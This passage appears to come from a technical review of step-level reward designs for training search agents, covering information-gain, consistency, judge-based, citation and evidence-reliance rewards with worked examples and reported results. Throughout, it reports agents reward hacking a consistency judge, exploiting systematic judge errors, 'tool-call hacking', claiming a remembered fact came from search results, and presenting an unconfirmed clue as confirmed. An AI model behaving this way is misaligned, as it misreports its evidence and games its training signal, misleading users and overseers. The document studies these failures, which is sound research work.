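P is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so long answers don't score low just because they are long. The final turn earns the usual F1 reward for the answer the agent gives. *A²TGPO* (2026) notes that the calculation adds only one pass of the model over the answer per turn.

For example, the answer to MuSiQue's question about the currency in the place where Billy Giles died is the pound sterling. Suppose that before any search the model gives "pound" a probability of 0.10, and "sterling" a probability of 0.40 after "pound". The product is 0.04, and its square root gives P = 0.20. All the probabilities here are invented, and the last two rows are alternatives to the first search.

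| Invented search result | P before | P after | Gain | Gain in log P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giles died in Belfast | 0.20 | 0.60 | +0.40 | +1.10 |
| Next search: Belfast is in Northern Ireland | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Next search: Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Alternative: a different Billy Giles died in Dublin | 0.20 | 0.05 | −0.15 | −1.39 |
| Alternative: a museum lists its ticket prices in pounds sterling | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 | +0.92 |

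The gains from the three proper searches add up to 0.70, the total rise in P. The second search gets no reward because the model can already locate Belfast without it. IGPO partly compensates by adding discounted later rewards to each earlier turn's credit, but this also gives credit to a needless search that comes before a good one.

The last column calculates the reward as the difference in log probability, which Zhao and colleagues give as IGPO's formula in their comparison of training methods. This version favours early progress on hard questions. A rise from 0.01 to 0.10 gives a reward of 0.09 in the original version and 2.30 in this one, where it is more than five times the reward for the rise from 0.60 to 0.90.

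Either version can provide a training signal when every attempt at a question fails, because some failed attempts raise the probability of the right answer more than others. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than with outcome rewards or earlier step rewards. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the measure to choose which partly finished attempts to continue, and *CIGPO* (2026) applies it to agents that read evidence in a controlled setting.

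The probability of a supplied answer isn't the same as the chance that the model would produce it. In the example, P starts at 0.20, although the model would write "pound sterling" unprompted only 4% of the time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, make a related objection, that likelihood can be inconsistent with what a model actually writes when it has only part of the evidence. They have the model answer the question before the first search and again after each one. If γ is the score of the answer after search t, the search earns

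$$r_t=0.5\,(\gamma_t-\gamma_{t-1}).$$

If the model first answers "euro" and then, after learning about Belfast, "pound sterling", the search gets a reward of 0.5. This method takes more compute than IGPO's calculation because the model has to write a new answer each time. Zhang and colleagues also use these extra answers as training examples, rewarding each according to its own score, so that the agent gets better at answering from incomplete evidence.

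The table averages F1 over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue for a 7-billion-parameter agent.

| Training | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 48.4 |
| Answer-score gain, with a fixed model writing the extra answers | 47.8 to 48.1 |
| Answer-score gain, with the agent writing them but not training on them | 47.5 |
| Training on the extra answers, without answer-score gain | 48.4 |
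| Both | 50.3 |

Neither component helped on average without the other. Using a stronger fixed model didn't solve the problem, since GPT-4o was one of the four tested. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the evaluator has to adapt as the agent's searches change. However, they report single scores, and their full method's F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA is 58.1 in one table and 59.7 in another, a gap nearly as large as the two-point improvement.

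Their comparison with other systems needs similar caution. On these three sets, OASES scores about 10 points higher than Search-R1 did in their test, but their own outcome-only agent scores 8 points higher, so most of the advantage doesn't come from rewarding searches. They also tested TIPS, another reward based on the likelihood of the answer. Its average F1 over five sets was 38.8, compared with 42.1 for Search-R1. They didn't test IGPO.

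### New material and repetition

StepSearch, which Zhang and colleagues class among the rewards based on document similarity, compares retrieved passages with gold ones. The similarity measure counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones. For each of n gold passages, let c be the highest similarity that any passage from the current search reaches, and m the highest from earlier searches. If the search returns k passages, its reward is

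$$r_t=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\,c_{i,t}-m_{i,t-1})-\frac{\text{number of repeated passages}}{k}.$$

Suppose a question has two gold passages and each search returns three passages. The first search's results have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the two gold passages, and it earns 0.5. The second search raises the similarity for the other gold passage to 0.8 but repeats one passage from the first search. Its gain is 0.35 and its penalty is 0.33, so it earns only 0.02 for finding the missing evidence.

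The penalty can easily outweigh the gains, because the gains in an attempt total at most 1 and a single search that returns only previously retrieved passages subtracts 1. An agent might therefore avoid a closely related query that it needs, since such queries often return some of the same passages. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, StepSearch averaged 42.4 F1, about the same as Search-R1.

### Why relevance, sufficiency and usefulness come apart

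The entries below show how each reward would treat three awkward passages for the Billy Giles question. They follow from the definitions and are not experimental results.

| Reward | Distractor: a different Billy Giles died in Dublin | Unsupported answer: museum prices in pounds sterling | Necessary link: Belfast is in Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | High | Low | Low |
| Sufficiency | 0 | 0, unless knowing the answer misleads the judge | Needed for a score of 1, unless the judge fills the gap from memory |
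| Probability gain | Negative | Positive | Near zero if the model already knows it |
| Answer-score gain | Zero if the answer was already wrong | Positive if the model copies the currency | Zero if the model already knows it |
| New material | Some credit for shared words | Little | Full credit |

A relevance judge compares one passage with the question, so distractors are the passages it is most likely to misjudge. He et al. describe an agent that had to find the birthplace of the founder of Leister Technologies. It retrieved text about Louis Leitz, who founded a company with a similar name, and gave his birthplace instead. Similar mistakes, in which the agent took irrelevant material to be about the right subject, made up 30.2% of the errors they classified by hand.

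Whether evidence is sufficient depends on the whole collection of passages. The passage about Belfast is essential, but only in combination with the other two, so a score that considers one passage at a time can't value it properly. Even with enough evidence, the agent may not use it. Before designing their rewards, He and colleagues trained an agent with ordinary GRPO and had GPT-4o judge the evidence behind its answers to 500 questions from each of two sets.

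| Question set | Wrong answers | Wrong despite sufficient evidence | Right answers | Right without sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 239 | 114 (48%) | 261 | 16 (6%) |
| MuSiQue | 407 | 127 (31%) | 93 | 0 |

A sufficiency reward would credit the searches in all 241 attempts that failed despite good evidence, and would give no credit for the 16 correct answers that lacked supporting evidence.

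Information gain measures usefulness in a way that depends on the agent as well as the evidence. If the agent tends to copy any currency it sees, the museum's price list makes it more likely to answer correctly, so the search earns a reward. The reward then reinforces searches that support this shortcut. But if the agent already remembers the right answer, a search that confirms it with a reliable passage barely changes the probability of a correct answer and earns almost no reward, even though the agent now has evidence for what it had only remembered.

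## Rewards for consistency with earlier reasoning

An agent can retrieve the right passage and then reason as if it hadn't. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) gives an example from Search-R1. The question asked what title Louisa Goldman's husband held. The first search returned a passage naming the parents of the banker Walter Sachs as Samuel Sachs and Louisa Goldman. The agent wrote that there was no information about her husband, ran the same search again, and eventually answered "partner", the position the passage gives for her son. A relevance reward could have credited the first search, but it wouldn't have discouraged the misreading that followed.

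Consistency rewards, which score whether a step follows from what came before it, are meant to fill this gap.

### Three links in a trajectory

Xu, Wu and colleagues score three links separately.

| Link | What should hold | Example of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning to query | The agent searches for what it has just written that it needs | It writes that it needs a singer's birthplace, then searches for perfume prices (invented) |
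| Retrieved information to reasoning | The next piece of reasoning draws on the new passages | It overlooks Louisa Goldman's husband |
| Reasoning to answer | The last piece of reasoning supports the answer | It reasons about parapsychology, then answers "reality television" |

A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the links from reasoning to query and from information to reasoning. For the link from reasoning to answer, a program checked whether the answer's wording appeared in the last piece of reasoning.

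These measurements are looser than the definitions behind them. By definition, reasoning has to be a valid summary of the passages or a valid deduction from them, but the judge's instructions require only that the agent "considers" the retrieved information, and an agent that misreads a passage has still considered it. The wording check is even looser, since an agent would pass if it wrote "she may have been born in Houston, but nothing confirms it" and then answered "Houston".

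Xu, Wu and colleagues applied the scores to 7-billion-parameter agents that other researchers had already trained.

| Agent | Question set | Exact match | Reasoning to query | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Natural Questions | 0.480 | 0.935 | 0.685 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 | HotpotQA | 0.433 | 0.817 | 0.564 | 0.774 |
| ReSearch | Natural Questions | 0.396 | 0.869 | 0.707 | 0.877 |
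| ReSearch | HotpotQA | 0.406 | 0.808 | 0.586 | 0.912 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | Natural Questions | 0.488 | 0.906 | 0.241 | 0.032 |
| Search-R1 with a format reward | HotpotQA | 0.436 | 0.827 | 0.236 | 0.122 |

The agents' searches usually matched the information needs they had stated. Search-R1 and ReSearch were least consistent in basing their reasoning on the information they retrieved, which they failed to do more than 40% of the time on HotpotQA.

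The agent with the format reward had the highest exact match and by far the lowest scores on two of the links. Xu, Wu and colleagues read its trajectories and found that it often wrote down what to look for next without commenting on the passages. In one case, it wrote that it needed to find out who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately and correctly answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". It may have read the name in a passage without writing it down, or it may have remembered it. The link scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because they compare pieces of text and don't test whether changing the evidence would change the answer. The scores also come only from trained agents, so they don't show that outcome rewards weakened the links.

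### Rewarding two of the links

Xu, Wu and colleagues then trained their own version of Search-R1 with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{EM}}+0.05\,R_{\text{info}}+0.02\,R_{\text{answer}},$$

where R_EM is exact match, R_info scores the link from information to reasoning, and R_answer scores the link from reasoning to answer. They left out the link from reasoning to query because it was already strong. Claude was too slow and expensive to use throughout training, so they trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to copy its verdicts on information and reasoning. This judge agreed with Claude on about 90% of 3,000 test examples, and with one member of the team on 91 of 100.

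The consistency rewards are small. A wrong answer with perfect links earns 0.07, while a right answer with broken links earns 1. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that raising the weight on either reward above 0.05 lowered average accuracy across the seven usual question sets.

| Training reward | Exact match | Information to reasoning | Reasoning to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
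| Plus information to reasoning | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| Plus reasoning to answer | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
| Plus both | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

The gain in accuracy is small but probably real. Three more training runs with the information reward averaged 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445, although there were no repeat runs of the baseline.

The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because the 14-billion-parameter judge supplied both the reward and the scores in the column for information and reasoning. The agent may partly have learned to write text that this judge scores highly. The gain was also uneven, with the score rising from 0.762 to 0.933 on Natural Questions but only from 0.349 to 0.354 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the agent has to combine several facts and consistency arguably matters more.

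The timing of the reward also mattered. In the runs above, training used exact match alone for the first pass through the data and then phased in the consistency rewards. When Xu, Wu and colleagues applied the information reward from the start, the link score reached 0.766, but exact match was only 0.433. They call this reward hacking and found that the agent also explored less. On MuSiQue, the early reward made the agent more consistent by this measure, raising the link score from 0.490 to 0.619, but the agent answered fewer questions correctly, with exact match falling from 0.206 to 0.174.

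### A judge for every step

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, use a judge model to score each step as a whole, a method they call Principle Process Reward (PPR). The judge is Qwen3-8B, which they fine-tuned on about 2,000 scored trajectories. For every step before the final answer, it reads the question, the earlier steps, and the new step's reasoning, query and search results.

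Xu, Li and colleagues say the judge's principles cover correctness, relevance and consistency. The judge's instructions list three principles: whether the agent extracts information correctly, whether its query is right, and whether it was right to search at all. The judge picks the principles that suit the step, scores each one, and divides the total by the maximum, so a step with 4 points out of 6 gets 0.67. The judge can therefore consider consistency with earlier steps, but doesn't score it separately. Training then combines the step scores with exact match so that steps in a failed attempt never earn a positive reward.

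With a 3-billion-parameter model, PPR averaged 0.375 exact match over the seven question sets, compared with 0.327 for Search-R1. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 0.400 and 0.376. The Search-R1 baseline for the smaller model may have been weak, because Jin and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter agents without the answer-match bonus averaged 0.382 and 0.389 on the same sets, though under different settings.

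To test the judge, Xu, Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,000 trajectories. Two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, scored the steps. The researchers discarded the roughly 15% of cases where the two models disagreed most and reviewed the smaller disagreements by hand. They labelled steps as good if they scored above the average of 0.652 and bad otherwise, then sampled 970 trajectories with good intermediate steps and 1,030 with bad ones. PPR's judge was right 61.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for Qwen3-8B without fine-tuning and about 51.5% for a judge that always answered "bad".

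The next table compares each judge's accuracy with how well a 3-billion-parameter agent did after training with it.

| Judge | Accuracy on the benchmark | Agent's average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None (Search-R1) | none | 0.327 |
| Skywork-V2 | 0.559 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.590 | 0.329 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.116 | 0.339 |
| PPR's judge | 0.613 | 0.375 |

Qwen3-235B had helped to label the benchmark, but its accuracy was only 0.116 because it often tried to answer the question instead of scoring the step. Training with it as the judge still produced the second-best agent. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy by only 2.3 points, but the agent's exact match rose by 4.6 points. Xu, Li and colleagues offer the most likely explanation, which is how reliably the judges formatted their scores. During training, the fine-tuned judge almost always returned a score in the required format, while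 the general-purpose models did so only 70% to 90% of the time. Fine-tuning may therefore have helped more by making usable scores more frequent than by making them more accurate.

### Learning from a judge that is often wrong

A judge with 61% accuracy can still be useful. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse GRPO with a judge that makes random mistakes. Let TPR be the share of good responses that the judge approves and FPR the share of bad ones that it approves. Then

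$$J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR},$$

which plays the same role as α − β in Wen and colleagues' analysis. If J is positive, training moves towards good responses, only more slowly than with a perfect judge. If J is negative, it moves towards bad ones. Experiments on programming tasks confirmed that the switch happens at about zero.

When good and bad examples are equally common, J is twice the accuracy minus 1. J is therefore about 0.23 for PPR's judge and 0.18 for the untuned model, compared with 1 for a perfect judge.

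Training time is limited, so slower learning can still produce a worse agent. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and inverted the test results for a random share of its groups of attempts. Performance fell by less than one point on average when they inverted results for 20% of the groups and by about two points at 30%, but it fell substantially at 40%. PPR's judge disagrees with the benchmark labels 39% of the time. The comparison is rough because PPR's agent also learns from exact match. The benchmark also splits graded scores into two classes, so steps of nearly equal quality, scored 0.64 and 0.66, get opposite labels.

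All of this assumes the judge's mistakes are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword, and points out that a model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. Suppose a judge approves 61% of good steps and 39% of bad ones, but 80% of bad steps that begin "The results confirm". For those steps, J is 0.61 − 0.80, or −0.19, so training favours the phrase over good reasoning. If the phrase is rare at first, these errors will barely change the judge's measured accuracy.

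In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that systematically rejecting some right answers did about as much harm as random noise. Systematically approving some wrong answers could make training stall at a lower level or collapse. Plesner and colleagues also replaced their code tests with language-model judges that predicted the test results. The trained model's best score was 0.900 with the real tests, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each score comes from a single run, and the two judges differed in both how often they were wrong and what they got wrong.

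In PPR's experiments, an agent trained with a poorly instructed step judge did worse than one trained without a judge. When the judge lacked the list of principles, the agent averaged 0.355 on the three single-fact question sets, compared with 0.491 for the full method and 0.429 for Search-R1, which has no step judge.

### Checking that the cited facts lead to the answer

Every step can follow from the one before while the agent skips most of the question. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, therefore check the finished response against everything the question asks for. Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, starts with a language model that splits each training question into single-fact statements, with blanks for the unknown names. The fragrance question would become "X is the singer behind the fragrance Curious" and "X was born in Y", where Y is the answer.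 The reward then takes three steps to compute:

1. A judge model looks for the name that the response gives for each blank. Statements with an empty blank don't count.
2. The judge decides whether the pages cited in the response support each completed statement.
3. A program starts from the answer and moves between supported statements that share a name. Statements it can't reach don't count.

The reward is the share of all statements that remain.

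| Invented response | Supported statements | Statements connected to the answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites pages for Britney Spears as the singer and McComb, Mississippi, as her birthplace | Singer, birthplace | Both | 1 |
| Cites a page for Britney Spears, but copies "McComb, Mississippi" from a page about railways | Singer | None | 0 |
| Assumes Beyoncé, and cites a page for her birth in Houston | Birthplace | Birthplace | 1/2 |

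Without the connection check, the response that copied from the railway page would earn 1/2 for a true fact that didn't lead to its answer. The Beyoncé response earns 1/2 because its names have to fit the cited pages and each other, but don't have to be correct. Zhang, Lv and colleagues give the rubric reward only when the final answer is right, so this response would get nothing. A wrong name in the middle of a chain could still earn credit if the agent reached the right answer.

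One of their training questions starts with a foundation that raises money for three health organisations. It leads through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s. An agent trained only on outcomes considered Ottawa and St. Paul but never identified the city. It used the last few clues to answer "St. Lawrence Parks Commission", which was correct and earned the full outcome reward. An agent trained with the rubric reward identified the city as Kingston, Ontario, and cited sources for the whole chain, but took 41 rounds, compared with 21 for the other agent.

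The same habit fails on a harder question, which asks for the nationality of a journalist whom a certain spy helped research a novel. The outcome-only agent couldn't identify the spy. It settled on David Ignatius, an American who writes spy novels, and answered "American", citing a page that confirmed his nationality. The agent trained with the rubric reward traced the spy, Nadezhda Ulanovskaya, and found that she had helped an Australian, Godfrey Blunden.

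Zhang, Lv and colleagues trained 4- and 30-billion-parameter models on 2,234 questions, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per attempt. They tested the models at that limit and at 128,000 tokens. The table shows average accuracy over four web-search benchmarks.

| Training | 4B, 64,000 tokens | 4B, 128,000 tokens | 30B, 64,000 tokens | 30B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.8% | 30.3% | 29.3% | 37.6% |
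| Then outcome reward | 27.8% | 28.7% | 35.6% | 37.0% |
| Then outcome and rubric rewards | 32.8% | 36.6% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

Outcome-only training improved performance at the shorter limit but slightly reduced it at the longer one. An agent that has learned to stop at the first plausible answer gains little from being allowed to search more.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues also counted statements on questions that all the 30-billion-parameter agents could solve. These questions had 10.1 statements on average. After imitation training, the agent supported and connected 4.5 of them. Outcome-only training lowered this to 4.0, and adding the rubric reward raised it to 5.2, still only about half. The drop after outcome-only training is fairly direct evidence that an outcome reward can make an agent's answers less well supported, although an agent may have found evidence that it didn't cite.

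The connection check accounts for much of the benefit. Removing it lowered the smaller model's average at the longer limit from 36.6% to 31.9%, erasing more than half of its lead over outcome-only training. The judge was much more accurate than PPR's. In a manual review of ten trajectories, 97.7% of its judgments about names were correct, as were 95.1% of its judgments about whether pages supported a statement. The sample is small, but a model can plausibly judge whether a page supports a statement more reliably than whether a step is good.

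### Staying consistent with a false assumption

The main objection to consistency rewards is that an agent can be consistently wrong. Suppose an agent working on the fragrance question assumes the singer is Beyoncé. It plans to find her birthplace and then the state. In its first search results, one passage gives Beyoncé's birthplace as Houston and another names Britney Spears as the singer behind Curious. The agent can follow its plan and answer "Houston, Texas", or it can drop the assumption and search for Britney Spears's birthplace.

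A reward for following the plan favours carrying on. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Search-P1*, have the agent write a plan before it searches and later score how well it carried the plan out. If q is a judge model's rating of the plan, n the number of planned steps, e the number carried out and a the number of actions taken, the score is

$$S_{\text{self}}=q\cdot\frac{e}{n}\cdot\frac{e}{a}.$$

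Suppose the judge rates the Beyoncé plan at 0.8. An agent that carries out both steps with two searches scores 0.8. An agent that switches after the first search has carried out one of two planned steps in two searches, so it scores 0.8 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.2.

Whether switching still pays depends on the weights. Xia and colleagues give the plan score a weight of 0.3 and the answer a weight of 0.6. Let p be the probability that switching leads to the right answer, and suppose that carrying on always leads to a wrong one with no partial credit. Switching then has the higher expected reward only if

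$$0.6\,p>0.3\,(0.8-0.2),\quad\text{that is, } p>0.3.$$

An agent that is still bad at recovering from mistakes could therefore learn not to try. In *Beyond Correctness*, the two consistency rewards add up to at most 0.07, so switching would increase the expected reward whenever it succeeded more than 7% of the time.

As a safeguard, Xia and colleagues also compare the agent's steps with a reference plan distilled from a stronger model's successful attempts, and use whichever score is higher. If the reference plan is to identify the singer and then find her birthplace, an agent that switches to it can score 1. The agent that carries on still keeps its 0.8, so the safeguard protects switching but does little to discourage the mistake. In their tests, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.3% accuracy with both scores, 44.2% without the score for following its own plan and 42.0% without the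 reference plan. Following a plan evidently helps on ordinary questions, but these averages don't show what happens after a false start.

The table shows how each score in this section would treat the two choices, assuming the agent that switches then answers correctly with citations. The entries follow from the scores' definitions, not from experiments.

| Score | What it compares | Stays with Beyoncé | Switches to Britney Spears |
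|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning to query | A query with the agent's own reasoning | High | High |
| Information to reasoning | Reasoning with the latest passages | High if the agent discusses the Houston passage | High |
| Reasoning to answer | The answer with the agent's own reasoning | High | High |
| PPR's step judge | A step with the search results and earlier steps | High unless the judge notices the ignored passage | High |
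| Following the plan in Search-P1 | Searches with the agent's own plan | High | Low |
| Citation-aware Rubric Rewards | Names in the response with cited pages | At most half, and nothing once the answer is marked wrong | Full |

Of these scores, only Citation-aware Rubric Rewards and the score for information and reasoning mainly measure consistency with evidence. PPR's judge considers both evidence and the agent's earlier claims. The other three measure only whether the agent is consistent with itself, so they would be just as high if everything it had written were false.

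An agent can even present its own earlier claim as retrieved evidence. In a case from Xu, Li and colleagues, an agent was asked whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is from Europe. It wrote from memory that King Diamond, who is Danish, was a German-born American singer. It then searched for the word "query", apparently copied from its instructions, and got a page about a Quaker practice. PPR's judge gave this step one point out of six because the search was useless, but accepted the claim about King Diamond's origins as correct. In its next step, the agent wrote that it had found the claim in the search results, and it correctly answered "King Diamond". This step was fully consistent with the agent's earlier reasoning, but nothing it had retrieved supported it. The judge doesn't score the step that contains the answer, so the agent wasn't penalized for inventing a source.

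False starts are common in long searches. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) attributes about 78% of failed attempts on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, to the agent never establishing a reliable direction. In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent built on GPT-4o. When the agent started from the most plausible of five hypotheses, its later evidence contradicted 24.0% of the claims it had accepted, compared with 46.4% when it started from the least plausible.

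Their remedy is a separate program that records which conclusions, plans and draft passages depend on each accepted claim. If strong enough contrary evidence turns up, the program withdraws the claim and whatever depended on it, but keeps findings that have other support. This program and a check before the agent accepts a claim together lowered the 46.4% figure to 20.2%. The measure favours the program because both use the same test for whether a claim is contradicted, but the agent also found more of the correct insights on one benchmark (17.9%, up from 12.9%).

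These studies show that agents often hold on to early mistakes, but not whether consistency rewards make this worse, because none of the agents were trained with such rewards. Researchers could test this by planting a false passage early in a search and a correction later, then counting how often an agent changes its answer before and after that training.

Rewards based on evidence can create a similar pressure. In the question about the journalist, one clue was that the spy's husband had blown his cover in Asia to a group of foreign officers. The agent trained with the rubric reward found an article in which an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai. It noticed the mismatch, decided it could cite the article anyway, and presented the clue as confirmed.

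## Rewards for depending on the evidence

A citation can fit a claim without contributing to the answer. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave a 7-billion-parameter model five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited an article about him. They then copied "Heath Ledger plays the" from its answer onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available.

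A relevance judge would rate the Ledger article highly whether or not the model had used it. A consistent explanation doesn't show that the model used the article either, because a model can write one after choosing its answer. The answer causally depends on the evidence if removing or altering the evidence would change it. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls it "tool-call hacking" when agents earn high rewards even though their reasoning doesn't causally depend on what their tools return.

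On Natural Questions, planting four words moved the citation for 14.0% of claims. For three search agents trained by other researchers from the same model, including Search-R1, the figure was between 12.8% and 14.7%. Training for right answers evidently did little to improve their citations, though the experiment could have missed a change of less than about seven points. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of test in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* and found that up to 57% of citations lacked a genuine link to the answer. But a citation that moves after planting shows only that surface wording can attract it, and the model may still have used the Ledger article the first time.

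### Changing the evidence for one question

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to find the birthplace of Cedar Museum's founder. One passage names the founder as Mara Lin, and another gives her birthplace as Bellhaven.

Suppose three agents all answer "Bellhaven". The first reads the passage, the second copies the first town named in it, and the third memorised the answer in training. The table gives invented examples of how each would respond to changes in the birthplace passage.

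| Version of the passage | Desired response | Copies the first town | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Bellhaven | Bellhaven | Bellhaven |
| Birthplace changed to Northwick | Northwick | Northwick | Bellhaven |
| Same text in HTML | Bellhaven | Bellhaven | Bellhaven |
| Birthplace removed | Search again or decline | Another town, if there is one | Bellhaven |
| Irrelevant sentence about Eastport added at the start | Bellhaven | Eastport | Bellhaven |

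Changing or removing the birthplace detects the agent that answers from memory, but only the irrelevant sentence detects the one that copies. The HTML version detects neither, though it would detect an agent that is sensitive to formatting in the way described earlier. Meng and colleagues tested their agents with six kinds of edit. Paraphrases and irrelevant insertions should leave the answer unchanged, while deletions and changes to a value, a relation or the scope of a claim should change it. Their agents still had trouble with scope, such as the difference between "none" and "not all".

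Answering every question several times during training would take a lot of compute, so Search-G1 and Contextual Information Policy Optimization (CIPO) use less compute to estimate the effect of missing evidence. SOAR instead checks whether the agent correctly reports where its answer came from.

### Search-G1: predicting the effect of removal

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, combine two experiments on the agent:

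1. **Answering without search.** The agent answers the question with retrieval disabled. If its response contains the right answer, its parametric memory was sufficient.
2. **Deleting the evidence.** The software takes a finished attempt, stops just before the answer, and deletes the retrieved passages but keeps the agent's queries and reasoning. The agent then answers again. If the answer changes, the original counts as relying on the evidence.

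The second experiment could miss real reliance, because the agent may have copied the crucial fact into its reasoning before the passages were removed. Removing the intermediate reasoning as well gave the same result in about 95% of the cases checked. The experiment could also find reliance where there is none, if an answer changes only because the gap in the text confuses the model.

Cheng and colleagues run these experiments on 300 questions they set aside. They then train two small classifiers, called readouts, to predict the results from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One readout uses the activations at the end of the prompt to estimate b, the probability that memory is sufficient. The other uses the activations at the end of the answer to estimate d, the probability that deleting the evidence would change the answer. During training,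 the readouts can score each attempt without generating another answer.

A wrong answer earns 0.05 and an unusable one −0.1. Right answers earn

$$R=\begin{cases}1+0.6\,d\,(1-b)-0.02\,c & \text{after searching}\\ 1+0.5\,b & \text{without searching,}\end{cases}$$

where c is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. The table applies this to right answers with invented values of b and d, and at most one search.

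| Behaviour | Agent probably doesn't know (b = 0.1) | Agent probably knows (b = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and relies on the evidence (d = 0.9) | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Searches but doesn't rely on it (d = 0.1) | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| Answers without searching | 1.05 | 1.45 |

The factor 1 − b is meant to limit the reward for searches the agent doesn't need. But if the agent searches once and answers correctly in every attempt at a question, that factor is the same for the whole group, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. Cheng and colleagues prove that training then favours relying on the evidence just as strongly when the agent already knows the answer as when it doesn't.

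The readouts go out of date because training changes what the agent knows, how it uses passages and how its activations represent both. Cheng and colleagues measured this with AUC, the probability that a readout scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. After 150 updates on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the original readouts for the 3-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.589 for reliance and 0.482 for whether the agent needed to search. Readouts the researchers kept refitting scored 0.878 and 0.786.

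They therefore repeat both experiments, refitting the readouts about every 25 updates. Without refitting, exact match on 2WikiMultiHopQA fell only from 0.368 to 0.357, but searches per question rose from 2.8 to 3.2. Refitting every 10 updates was worse than never refitting, with an exact match of 0.333 and 3.6 searches per question. So accuracy doesn't closely follow how recently the readouts were refit.

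The main comparison used Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, each trained four times. To measure reliance independently of the readouts, Cheng and colleagues took questions the agent had answered correctly after a search, replaced the answer in the retrieved documents with a false alternative, and had the agent answer again. The table shows results for the smaller model on Natural Questions. Search-R1 here includes a bonus of 0.5 for correct answers given without a search.

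| Agent | Exact match | Searches per question | Kept its answer after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search without training | 0.250 | 2.2 | 6.9% |
| Search-R1 | 0.352 | 3.3 | 4.9% |
| IGPO | 0.414 | 3.0 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 as judge of support | 0.402 | 3.2 | 3.8% |
| Search-G1 | 0.453 | 2.1 | 3.4% |

With the larger model, Search-G1 scored 0.512 on exact match and Search-R1 scored 0.417. Search-G1's lead over Search-R1 is statistically reliable at both model sizes, but its lead of less than two points over the most accurate of the ten trained baselines is not.

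Three human annotators also judged whether the retrieved passages supported 180 right answers from each of several agents. They found full support for 73% of Search-G1's answers, 68% with the GPT-5 judge and 47% with Search-R1. Without the reliance reward, Search-G1's share was 45%, so the reward seems to matter. When Cheng and colleagues compared agents on the same 600 questions and included wrong answers, Search-G1 and the GPT-5 judge were practically tied.

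### CIPO: discouraging searches that only confirm a guess

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, target an agent that guesses first and then searches only to confirm its guess. They measure how much each new set of passages affects the agent's next step. The software takes the reasoning and query that the agent wrote after a search and calculates their probability twice, once normally and once with the new passages masked so that the model can't attend to them. If the step a has m tokens, h is everything before the passages E, and π is the model's probability, the score is

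$$s=\frac{1}{m}\Big[\log\pi(a\mid h,E)-\log\pi(a\mid h,E\text{ masked})\Big].$$

Suppose the agent is looking for the singer behind the fragrance "Curious", and a passage names Britney Spears. The probabilities below are invented, and each is a geometric mean of per-token probabilities.

| First guess | Next step | Passage visible | Passage masked | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyoncé | Switches to Britney Spears | 0.60 | 0.30 | +0.69 |
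| Beyoncé | Carries on with Beyoncé | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.22 |
| Britney Spears | Carries on with Britney Spears | 0.60 | 0.55 | +0.09 |

Unlike a reward for following a plan, this score rewards an agent for dropping a false assumption. It gives little credit to an agent that guessed correctly and then checked, even though checking was sensible. It can also fail to credit evidence that the agent retrieved twice, because the masking covers only the latest passages.

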